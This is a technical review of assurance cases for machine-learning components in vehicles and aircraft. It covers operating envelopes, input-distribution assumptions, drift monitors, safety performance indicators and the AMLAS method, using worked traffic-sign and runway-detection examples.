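# Assurance cases for machine-learning components: operating envelopes, input assumptions and drift alerts

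## Background: assurance cases, learned components and their inputs

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If a system's failure could do harm, engineers write an assurance case before the system goes into service, independent assessors look for flaws in it, and the operator keeps it up to date for as long as the system runs. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call it the most widely used way of showing that an autonomous system meets its safety requirements.

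A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A typical example is the traffic-sign recogniser in a car, which takes a camera image and outputs the name of a sign. Engineers can claim only that such a component performs well enough if its inputs stay within stated conditions and resemble the data on which the developers tested it, and most of the difficulty lies in these requirements on its inputs.

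### The parts of an assurance case

The field's international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within certain limits, with limited uncertainty, for a certain time and under stated conditions. "The recogniser is reliable" does not meet this definition because it doesn't define reliability or state any limits, uncertainty, duration or conditions. Evidence is data that supports a claim, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually through smaller claims that are each easier to support than the one above. Context specifies the circumstances in which a claim applies, and an assumption is a statement that the argument needs and takes as true.

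Suppose a manufacturer wants to argue that its sign recogniser makes few enough mistakes. Here is a simplified version of the case it could make, with invented figures.

- Goal G1: The recogniser misreads at most 2% of the signs that the car passes.
- Context C1: Public roads in the European Union, by day and by night, without snow or fog.
- Strategy S1: Argument from the error rate on a set of test images.
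- Assumption A1: The car meets signs and conditions in about the same proportions as the test images contain them.
- Goal G2: The recogniser misreads at most 2% of the test images. Solution Sn1: the test report.
- Goal G3: The answers recorded as correct for the test images are correct. Solution Sn2: an audit by a second team.

The labels come from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing such arguments that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) identifies GSN as the most adopted notation for this purpose. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the current rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims appear as rectangles called goals, reasoning steps as parallelograms called strategies, and references to evidence as circles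 called solutions. An assumption is an oval with the letter A. Arrows with solid heads show what supports what, and arrows with hollow heads link a goal or strategy to its context and assumptions. SCSC warns that the notation only documents an argument that somebody asserts, so a diagram alone does not prove the claims in it.

The toy case depends heavily on A1. If the roads differ from the test set, G1 can be false even when both lower goals are true and supported by impeccable evidence. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound only if the premises are also true. When the mix of signs on the road changes, the argument remains valid but is no longer sound, and nobody can tell this from reading it.

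GSN defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, which applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attached it. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the main rival notation, an assumption that needs explicit justification becomes a side-claim with its own support, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains. The second approach seems better for assumptions about data, and an author working in GSN can follow it by turning A1 into a goal, since A1 is a statement that somebody can check.

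### Why the specification is missing

In ordinary software assurance, engineers specify what a component must do, refine this into specifications for smaller pieces, and verify each piece against its own specification. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that a component's behaviour is fully specified in this way, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that using a training set in place of a specification violates this assumption. Some perception tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, may not be specifiable at all. An official manual gives the shapes and colours of traffic signs, but no manual describes the pixels that a camera records when a sign stands half behind a branch, in low sun, with a sticker on it. Developers use machine learning in such cases because they cannot write the rules.

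The examples in a training set do not fill the gap. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that they are necessarily incomplete and not guaranteed to represent future inputs. Training also does not verify the model. It adjusts the model to agree with the examples, as far as the model and the algorithm allow, so that agreement is not independent evidence that the model is correct.

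Partial specifications exist. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) turn "identify pedestrians" into a testable requirement that the box the model draws around each pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. This requirement does not describe the images on which the model has to succeed.

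In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) observes that conventional software projects seldom have complete specifications either, since much of what clients expect is tacit and developers work until the result is good enough. The difference she sees is that traditional engineering builds confidence on rigorous reasoning, domain knowledge and expert judgment, whereas generative AI rests on a statistical foundation, so any assurance about its results can only be a statement of probability. Her subject is generative AI, but the point applies to any model fitted to data.

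Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone is insufficient where people need very high confidence, and that engineers must also understand how critical components work inside. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) reports that adequate means of analysing learned models are lacking, and concludes that designers typically have to move responsibility for safety to other parts of the system. Without a specification or adequate means of analysis, the evidence for the learned component itself is largely its score on a test.

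### What a test score covers

Let x be an input, y the right answer and f the model. The error rate of f is the probability that f(x) differs from y when pairs (x, y) come from some distribution P:

error(f, P) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from P.

A test on images drawn from P_test estimates error(f, P_test), but the assurance case requires error(f, P_op), where P_op is the distribution in operation. Developers have often assumed the two are equal. Hodge and colleagues describe this as the closed-world assumption, under which training, test and operational data all come independently from one distribution.

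Suppose the sign recogniser misreads 1% of signs by day and 20% by night, and that 5% of the test images show night scenes. Its test error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, just within the 2% limit of goal G1. In a northern winter, when half of the driving takes place in the dark, the error rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. Only the share of night scenes has changed, since the model is the same and the list of permitted conditions already included night. An assurance case therefore needs to state the input distribution (how often each kind of input occurs) as well as the permitted conditions. An estimate of the distribution expected in use is called an operational profile.

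A test can also resemble the training data too closely. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a model to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have leaked information from the training images into the validation images. They therefore split the data by runway, using 22 runways for training and 5 others for validation. A good score on runways the model had already seen would have given little evidence of how it would perform at a new airport.

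### Three regions of the input space

The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which the developer intends the component to work. In driving and aviation, it is called the operational design domain (ODD). The envelope covers only some of the images that the car's camera could produce. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for the European market. An image of that sign is an out-of-scope input, meaning that it lies outside the envelope and the claims in the assurance case do not apply to it.

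By contrast, the car should read a rare European sign, but only a handful of training images show it, and the model may never have learned it. The sign is inside the operating envelope but out-of-distribution, the term engineers use for an input unlike the training and test data. The Chinese sign is also out-of-distribution, because the term depends on whether an input resembles the data, not on whether the car is permitted to operate there.

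A model can misread a common sign, such as a give-way triangle, even after training on thousands of images of it. Hodge and colleagues explain that this can happen when a developer chooses the training settings that give the best overall score, but the model doesn't learn that particular sign under those settings. Such an input is inside the envelope and the training region but outside the model scope, which is the set of inputs the model gets right. Dario and colleagues call the result an in-distribution error. One known source is the adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image in a way humans can't perceive to mislead the model. No one can map the full model scope, because that would require knowing both the right answer and the model's answer for every possible input.

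The two groups use "out-of-distribution" differently. Hodge and colleagues count the misread common sign as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. The narrower usage of Dario and colleagues is preferable, because an input's resemblance to the data does not determine whether the model reads it correctly. A model may misread a common sign and read a rare one perfectly well.

Diagrams of these regions usually show the training data inside the envelope, because safety authorities recommend specifying the envelope first and then collecting data to match it. In practice, much of the data can fall outside it. Dario and colleagues compared a public set of synthetic runway images with the envelope for their landing task, using only the aircraft's position and attitude. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (about 64%) lay inside the envelope, and the team discarded the rest before training.

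### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift, or drift, is a change from the test distribution to the operating distribution. The joint distribution of inputs x and right answers y factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and shifts are usually classified by which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues cite a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, where brightness and contrast differ but a stop sign is still a stop sign. Worn camera mountings, heavier rain than the designers expected, or importing a car designed for American roads to Britain can cause the same kind of shift.

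In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, during a season of roadworks, temporary speed limits may go from one sign in a hundred to one in ten, though each sign looks the same as before. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class. This is the extreme case, in which the frequency of a class rises from zero and the model has no label for it.

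In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) changes. Suppose a recogniser reports the speed limit in force, and a government lowers the limit that an existing numberless sign stands for. The correct output changes although the images do not, so a check on the images alone cannot detect the shift.

### Monitors, drift tests and alerts

A per-input monitor accepts or rejects one input or output at a time. It may apply a rule about the envelope, such as that the satellite position must lie in Europe. It may compare the input with the training data. Dario and colleagues did this by measuring the brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges in each image and flagging any image with an extreme value. Or it may check the model's output for signs of a mistake, such as a low confidence score.

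A drift test statistically checks a batch or stream of inputs for a change in distribution. A per-input monitor cannot replace it, as the winter example shows. Each night image resembles the night images in the training set, so a monitor that compares single images with the training data is unlikely to reject it. But in a batch of 1,000 signs, 500 are seen at night, whereas about 50 would be expected from the test distribution. A drift test cannot replace a per-input monitor either, because one Chinese sign among 1,000 European ones barely changes the statistics of the batch.

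When a monitor or drift test crosses its threshold, it raises an alert, a signal to which the designers have assigned a response. A person may take over, the developers may start collecting new data, or the system may switch to a fallback such as slowing down or using a simpler method. The false alarm rate measures how often alerts occur while the assumption still holds. If four image checks each flag the most extreme 1% of ordinary images, up to 4% of ordinary images will trigger at least one check. At one image per second, that is up to 144 false alarms an hour. Hodge and colleagues therefore want detector requirements to specify a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, instead of a "robust" detector.

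Detection delay is the time, or the number of inputs, between a change and the alert. A lower threshold generally shortens it but causes more false alarms. Testing in batches adds further delay. If winter conditions set in halfway through a batch of 1,000 signs, a test at the end of the batch cannot raise an alert until 500 signs later. At an error rate of 10.5%, the recogniser will by then have misread about 53 of those 500 signs, whereas goal G1 allowed for 10.

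## How the argument joins a performance claim, its data assumptions and an alert

The central claim about a learned component is a conditional:

*If the inputs come from distribution P and lie within envelope E, the probability that the component fails on an input is at most p, with confidence c.*

The developer must supply something for each term, starting with a definition of "fails" that takes harm into account. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and car companies, that the usual measures of error in machine learning ignore how dangerous a mistake is. If a pedestrian detector misses a person, the car can kill them, whereas a false detection causes needless hard braking. A developer may therefore need a separate p for each kind of mistake.

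The developer has to supply checkable conditions for E and an operational profile for P. The limit p comes from the risk that the whole vehicle is allowed to pose, which engineers usually state per hour rather than per input. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a detector that fails on one obstacle in 1,000. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, but 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one every hour. P must therefore include the number of inputs per hour.

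The confidence c concerns the luck of the draw in testing. With R(f) for the true failure rate under P, R̂(f) for the rate measured on n test examples and ε for a margin that shrinks as n grows, the developer wants

Pr[R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + ε] ≥ c,

where the probability is over the choice of the n examples, drawn independently from P. A confidence of 95% means that at most one test set in 20 would give a bound that is too low. It does not cover the possibility that P was the wrong distribution, however high c is.

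A conditional performance claim also gives no assurance when its condition is false. The assurance case therefore needs to claim that an alert follows within d inputs of the condition failing, and that the response takes effect within a further r inputs. Errors made during these delays count towards the error limit. The sign recogniser from the toy case has an error rate of 1.95% in test conditions and 10.5% in a northern winter, with a limit of 2%. Suppose it reads 100,000 signs in a year, the alert comes 500 signs after winter sets in, and the response takes another 200. The expected number of misread signs is 99,300 × 1.95% + 700 × 10.5% ≈ 2,010, or 2.01%, which exceeds the manufacturer's limit even though the recogniser passed its test and the alert worked.

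### AMLAS and its deployment argument

AMLAS, the University of York method set out in 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, places these claims within a complete safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its current form and illustrates it with a detector for stop signs on British roads. Each of the six AMLAS stages ends with an argument pattern, a GSN template for the developer to fill in.

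1. **Scoping.** Engineers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle. The detector must find a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into terms that suit a model. The detector must reach a mean average precision (a score that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes) of at least 0.90, and must keep it across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.
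3. **Data management.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. It also adds synthetic images because heavy rain is too rare in the collection.
4. **Model learning.** The developers train many candidates, choose one, and log their reasons.
5. **Verification.** Testing uses data that played no part in development, including such cases as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light.
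6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model on the vehicle's hardware, repeats the tests there, and argues that the component will stay safe in use.

Stages 3 and 5 do not sample from P. The example specifies equal numbers of images of every sign in the Highway Code, and Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to over-represent difficult cases. Both choices help expose weaknesses, but the share of errors on such a set does not estimate p. To estimate p, the developer has to measure the error rate separately for each condition and weight each rate by the condition's probability under P.

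The 2021 version of the deployment pattern sets out most clearly what has to happen afterwards. Its top claim, G6.1, is that the component still meets its safety requirements once deployed. Part of the support is a claim about operation:

- G6.3: The component continues to meet its safety requirements during operation.
  - G6.6: The design of the wider system tolerates the component's foreseeable mistakes and the failure of assumptions made during development.
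    - G6.8: Monitoring will identify any behaviour that could violate a safety requirement.
    - G6.9: The system can respond acceptably to what the monitoring reveals.
  - G6.7: The behaviour observed in operation continues to satisfy the requirements.

A monitor that isn't connected to a response supports G6.8 but not G6.9, so G6.6 and G6.3 also fail. G6.7 requires a record of how the component performs in service instead. Hawkins and colleagues leave the argument for G6.7 to other guidance.

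The 2025 version renumbers the claims, so G6.3 and G6.6 now concern integration tests and there is no G6.7. Only G6.4 covers life after release, and it states that a process will acceptably manage any violation of the deployment assumptions. A new document, the deployment assumptions log, records what the developers assumed about hardware, sensors and software libraries, which inputs they expect, and how they will recognise use outside the safe scope. The log is an improvement, but keeping the older split between monitoring and response would be better, because a reader could accept "acceptably managed" without noticing that either was missing. The three pieces of evidence in the new pattern are a report on the hardware and software platform, a test plan and test results, all of which can be produced before the component enters service. Paterson and colleagues list monitoring that keeps the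 requirements and evidence valid through life among their open questions.

They also distinguish online monitoring, which compares the component's performance in use with its requirements, from offline monitoring, which looks for signs that the requirements are no longer suitable. Their example of offline monitoring is a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Use of the system revealed that it could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard missing from the original analysis. A monitor that counted wrong classifications would not have detected this, since the classification was right.

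### What documentation contributes

Developers often publish a model with a model card, a short document that lists the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A datasheet describes how a data set was collected and what it covers. A model card for the sign recogniser might restrict it to European roads without snow or fog, but a document can't enforce that restriction, and the recogniser will keep running when a car drives into fog. Koopman (2024), in slides on safety cases for automated vehicles, asks who or what enforces the operational limits assumed in a safety case.

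Dataset documentation can supply what a monitor has to check. If the datasheet records the share of night scenes among the test images, for example, a drift test can use that share as its baseline. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, derive monitors from documentation in this way. They go through the evidence, assumptions, context and justifications in the safety case and ask which real-world changes would invalidate the argument. For a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, the case includes the description of the training data as context, which shows the need for a monitor that recognises when a speaker is not an adult.

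### Turning an assumption into a checked claim

Hawkins and colleagues give an example of how a recorded assumption becomes a checked one. The developers of a pedestrian detector assume that people will use it only in daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver if the level falls below the one stated in the description of the operating environment. A checked claim of this kind has five parts: a measurable quantity, a threshold, a time window, a responsible person and a response. The table lists these parts for the daylight assumption, for assumption A1 of the toy case (that the car meets conditions in the same proportions as the test images) and for an example from Picardi and colleagues. The time windows, responsible people and threshold of 130 are invented.

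| Assumption | Quantity | Threshold | Window | Person | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight use only | Light level at the camera | Lowest level in the envelope | 2 seconds | Driver | Take over |
| 5% of signs appear at night | Share of signs passed at night, whole fleet | 5.3% | 62,000 signs | Safety engineer | Stop using the recogniser at night |
| The car meets a certain class of object once in 10 hours | Number of times the model reports that class | 130 | 1,000 hours | Safety engineer | Find the cause and reassess the risk |

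The 5.3% in the second row follows from the argument. With error rates of 1% by day and 20% by night, a night share of s gives an overall error of 1% + 19% × s, which reaches the 2% limit at s = 5.3%. That is barely above the expected 5%, so the night share in a small sample would often cross the threshold by chance. If the signs were independent, the fleet would have to pass about 62,000 of them for the gap to equal three standard deviations, which would reduce false alarms to roughly one window in 700. Signs are not independent, since one night drive passes many of them, so the window has to be longer. A manufacturer that can't wait that long needs a recogniser whose expected error is further below the 2% limit.

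In the third row, the expected count in 1,000 hours is about 100, and it would exceed 130 by chance in fewer than one window in 500. But the monitor counts the model's reports, so a rise may mean that the car is meeting more of these objects or that the model is reporting objects that aren't there. If the objects become more common in conditions where the model misses them, the count may not rise.

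Picardi and colleagues give two reasons for this difficulty. Shifts are hard to detect in inputs as complex as images, and the right answer is often unavailable in operation. They suggest using other sources of information to get around both problems. A moisture sensor can indicate fog, and the developers will have measured beforehand how fog affects the classifier. If satellite positioning places a British car on a motorway and the recogniser reports a 30 mph limit, the report is probably false. On a drone with a six-channel camera, developers may know that when channels 1, 3 and 4 agree on an answer, channel 2 gives the same answer with probability 0.98, so disagreement in more than 2% of those cases suggests a shift. Each method adds its own assumption. Roadworks can lower the limit on a motorway, for instance, so the frequency of 30 mph reports is better evidence than any single report.

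### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) that formally link measurements to the safety case. An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to one claim. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that a measurement needs both the threshold and the claim to be an SPI. Cornering smoothness, for example, matters to passengers but may have no bearing on the crash rate. Even a camera's rate of missed detections becomes an SPI only when the safety case states how low it must be, given the other sensors and the operating conditions.

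When a safety performance indicator (SPI) crosses its threshold, the associated claim is false and the argument needs repair. But Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that a claim can be false while its SPI stays within bounds, because the SPI detects only some of the ways the claim can fail.

If an SPI shows that data assumption A1 is false, goal G1 has lost its support but may still be true. Suppose the night share falls from 5% to 2% in summer. The operating mix no longer matches the test images, yet the error rate drops to 1.38%. Similarly, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a shift may not make operation unsafe at once, but may invalidate the data that developers used to set a monitor's threshold. The first response to an alert on a data assumption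 should therefore be to find out which claims depended on that assumption.

An SPI also differs from a monitor that can stop a car. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* gives the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident doesn't show that the rate is too high, because it may be the one the safety case allows. Only the history of the whole fleet can show whether there have been too many incidents, and by then there is nothing for an individual car to react to.

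UL 4600 requires leading SPIs as well as lagging ones. Lagging SPIs count harm already done, such as collisions, while leading SPIs track events that can warn of trouble before an accident, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Ratiu and colleagues examine how this scheme could still fail. A safety case may contain too many claims to cover with SPIs, the leading indicators may not predict the accidents that occur, or engineers may find the cause too late. They propose "meta-SPIs" to monitor the SPIs themselves. One of these records every vehicle-level loss that no lower-level SPI signalled beforehand. The manufacturer can learn from it that its warnings are inadequate, but only after a loss.

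### What an alert triggers

The mildest response is to reject a single output. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that ignores a pedestrian's disappearance for a few frames, because people do not suddenly vanish. They also describe a detector that is right in only 80% of frames but decides by majority over several frames. If errors in five frames were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. The real gain is smaller because consecutive frames are similar, and a branch that hides the pedestrian in one frame probably hides them in the next.

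If rejecting single outputs is not enough, the system switches to its fallback, which also needs evidence. Hawkins and colleagues say an argument that relies on human oversight should allow for automation bias, the tendency of people to trust an automated system too readily. For example, if a detector fails at the entrance to a tunnel, a driver who has stopped watching the road may not react in time.

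The third response is to restrict the envelope. According to Ratiu and colleagues, the operator can lower the vehicles' speed or use a geofence, a virtual boundary, to keep them out of certain areas. A restriction can repair the argument without changing the model. If the manufacturer of the sign recogniser excludes night driving, the claim's condition is true again and the expected error rate is 1%. The manufacturer must then state the smaller envelope in the safety case, and something in the car must enforce it.

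If no restriction is enough, the operator withdraws the system, which for vehicles means taking the fleet out of service. The last response is to retrain the model and argue the assurance case again.

The responses are ordered from least to most disruptive, but an operator need not try each in turn. If an alert reveals a lethal fault of unknown cause, grounding comes before diagnosis. Ratiu and colleagues make the time allowed for a response depend on both the increase in risk and the size of the fleet, because 10,000 cars accumulate as much exposure in one hour as a single car does in 10,000 hours.

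Software in the car can carry out the first two responses by itself. Restriction, withdrawal and retraining require a judgment about the safety case, which Picardi and colleagues do not expect anyone to automate. In their process, an alert leads to an impact assessment. People who know why the monitor exists decide whether the model, the safety case or both must change, and they record their reasons.

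### Arguing the case again after retraining

A retrained model is a new model, and even a small change in the data can alter its behaviour unpredictably. Picardi and colleagues report that current practice would therefore require repeating the whole AMLAS process after every update. This is expensive and discourages updates that would make the system safer. They propose transfer assurance, named after transfer learning, in which developers keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only some layers. Transfer assurance would likewise keep the parts of the safety case that the change did not affect.

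If the manufacturer in the toy case added night images and retrained the recogniser, this would save work mainly on data and labels, and much less on testing. The audit of the old test labels (G3) still stands, so only the new images need an audit. The test result (G2) no longer applies because it describes the old model, and the manufacturer has to repeat the test on daytime images as well, in case the new model has become worse at them. A1 needs new proportions. The monitors need checking too, because thresholds set on the old model's confidence scores may not suit the new one. Even if most of the network is frozen, the tests and monitor checks are still needed, because retraining the last few layers can alter every output.

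Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for assuring only part of an incrementally trained model, and that no guidance exists on whether to collect new data, divide a class into subclasses or restrict the scope. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an update that preserves what a component guarantees to neighbouring components may need only local re-assurance, while a change in the boundaries between components can invalidate several claims elsewhere. For a learned component, that guarantee is the conditional claim, so the manufacturer has to establish the claim for the new model before it can leave the rest of the case unchanged.

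### Assurance cases that change in operation

A learned component's assurance case can become unsound after operation begins even if it was sound when the system was approved. The sign recogniser's case, for example, can be sound in June and unsound in December although nobody made a mistake in June. This departs from the traditional view, which *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises. In that view, engineers establish enough confidence at design time to approve the system and should not have to update the argument often, because a need to change it after operation begins means that it was invalid from the start.

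The alternative goes back to *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015), which uses an aviation example to argue for safety cases that support proactive management throughout a system's life. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* describes the aim as checking, while the system runs, whether the safety assumptions made at design time still hold. The paper combines these checks with modular safety cases, which divide a large argument into connected parts. An alert can then point to the part that needs work.

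Later research has tried to connect measurement to argument more exactly. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) ties safety indicators to the risk model behind a system's protective measures, so that measurements can revise the estimated risk. It demonstrates the idea on autonomous aircraft taxiing. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews earlier methods and finds that they do not directly address how to regenerate an argument automatically or how to connect the stages of a system's life. It proposes a process that would do both.

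Much of the 2026 work concerns what an alert should convey. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, while the claim in the case is about a probability, and that the system may not even be able to detect reliably whether it is raining. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use SPI results to raise or lower confidence in particular claims during operation. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add a trigger for changes to the model, which input monitors do not cover. Many applications need this alert because they depend on a large language model that another company maintains and may change without notice, so the system's owner cannot freeze the version it tested.

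Once SPIs are linked to claims, software can mark, within seconds of an alert, every claim that has lost its support. Writing a new argument is harder to automate because it means deciding which conditions to exclude or what new evidence would be enough. For those decisions, the human assessment that Picardi and colleagues describe remains the safer choice.

### Relying on independent safeguards instead

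Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient for very high confidence. They would base the argument on independent safeguards and trust the learned component as little as possible. A car that takes its speed limit from the recogniser could also carry a map of permanent limits, and a simple program could cap the speed at the mapped limit. If the recogniser then mistakes a 30 for an 80, the cap still applies, whether the cause was darkness, a sticker or a shift that no drift test has detected yet.

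*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes such an architecture, in which guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region and a recovery action brings it back. The guards in its example contain no machine learning, because they need higher assurance than the learned sensor, and learning could make their behaviour unverifiable. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) likewise uses diverse components and several layers of defence to reduce how much any one learned component must be trusted. AMLAS can accommodate this approach, since Hawkins and colleagues allow less demanding requirements for a learned component when conventional components provide redundancy.

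However, many safeguards also have to sense their surroundings, since the map does not show roadworks that started this morning. A guard against hitting pedestrians needs their locations, and in the example from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, the sensor that feeds the guards contains machine learning. The guard's logic may be simple enough to verify completely, but its actions depend on the sensor's output.

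A second sensor helps less than its error rate suggests if both sensors fail in the same conditions. Suppose the recogniser misreads 2% of signs and a second camera system, used as a guard, fails on 1%. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 0.02% of signs. Now suppose that 5% of signs are in fog, where the recogniser fails on 30% and the guard on 15%, while the overall rates remain 2% and 1%. In fog alone, both fail on 5% × 30% × 15% ≈ 0.23% of all signs, about 11 times as many. The rate at which both fail now depends on how often there is fog, so the guard needs its own conditional claim, with its own envelope, input distribution and alert. A safeguard that needs no learned perception, such as the map, is therefore the better choice where one exists.

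## How an operating envelope and its input distribution are specified

The claim about a learned component refers to an operating envelope E and an input distribution P, so nobody can check it until the developer has written both down. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, offers a detailed official starting point in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 (EASA, 2024). *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) quotes EASA's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a learned component is specifically designed to function as intended, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day.

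A developer could satisfy that sentence with "Europe, in daylight", but the detailed objectives in EASA's paper require the developer to name the operating parameters, give each a range, and state where one parameter's range depends on another's value. The data must follow the right distribution over those ranges, and experts in the component and the surrounding system must review the parameters, ranges and dependencies.

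EASA also separates the envelope of the whole system from that of the learned component, which is often narrower. For example, an aircraft may be allowed to land in rain while its runway detector works only in dry weather. The safety case must then explain who or what finds the runway when it rains. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on defining these envelopes, and proposes a tabular language for writing them down.

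### Why ranges are too weak

Suppose a runway detector is permitted to operate in daylight or at dusk, in dry air or light rain. In this invented example, it misses the runway in 0.1% of images in dry daylight, 0.2% when it is either dusk or raining, and 2% when it is both. An airline that flies only in dry daylight would have an error rate of 0.1%, while one that flies only at dusk in rain would have a rate of 2%, even though both stay within the permitted conditions. Similarly, the sign recogniser's error rate rose in winter without any change in its permitted conditions.

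Stating how common each condition is narrows the gap. If 20% of the images show dusk, 20% show rain, and a share b show both, the error rate is

0.1% × (0.6 + b) + 0.2% × (0.4 − 2b) + 2% × b = 0.14% + 1.7% × b.

The share b can range from 0 to 20%, so the error rate is between 0.14% and 0.48%. If dusk and rain are independent, b is 4% and the rate is 0.21%. At an airport with frequent evening storms, b might be 15% and the rate 0.40%. The developer therefore needs the joint distribution of any conditions that raise the error rate more in combination than they do separately. Cappi and colleagues note that Toulouse and Montreal have different weather, and that a developer can specify a separate distribution for each airport.

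### A worked example: landing by camera

Cappi and colleagues at Airbus, the French railway SNCF and several research institutes specified an envelope for a system that uses a camera to land an aircraft. A learned detector draws a box around the runway, and later stages calculate the aircraft's position from the runway's four corners. The envelope begins with six geometric parameters that define what the team calls the generic landing approach cone. The last column gives each parameter's main effect on the image.

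| Parameter | Range | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, along the runway's centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (148 m to 5.6 km) | Size of the runway |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | How flattened the runway looks |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | How far the runway slants |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | −10° to 10° | Position from left to right |
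| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Position from top to bottom |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | Tilt |

Four further conditions apply. The runway must have the "piano", a row of stripes near its start. The aircraft must be within the approach cone of only one runway, because the detector can't determine which of two parallel runways the pilot wants. The whole runway must be visible. The landing must take place in clear daylight without clouds or rain.

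The team added the daylight condition because Google Earth Studio, the program that generated its images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. The team later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary the weather and lighting, and declared the restriction obsolete. A limit in an envelope may reflect the developer's tools rather than a known weakness of the model, and the safety case should record which of these is the reason.

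The example also shows why an envelope should account for dependencies between parameters. At 3 nautical miles, the range of vertical path angles puts the aircraft between about 213 and 369 metres above the runway, and at the near limit between about 6 and 10 metres. Separate ranges for distance and height would include an aircraft 369 metres up and only 148 metres from the aiming point, which is far too high for a landing approach.

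A condition can also exclude part of a stated range. The aiming point lies 300 metres beyond the runway's threshold, so an aircraft 148 metres short of the aiming point has already crossed the threshold. The start of the runway is then behind the camera, and the aircraft fails the condition that the whole runway be visible. This condition therefore excludes the last part of the stated distance range.

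### What the LARD images say about representativeness

Cappi and colleagues checked their own dataset, LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), against this envelope. Dario and colleagues later found that only 64% of LARD's training images (7,868 of 12,212) were inside the approach cone.

Cappi and colleagues adopt a definition under which a dataset is representative if it covers the full range of every parameter and each parameter follows its specified distribution. The training images may well meet the first condition, since the team's plots show aircraft positions throughout the cone, but they fail the second because 36% of them lie where the specified distribution is zero. A monitor threshold set on all 12,212 images would therefore partly reflect landings that the envelope excludes.

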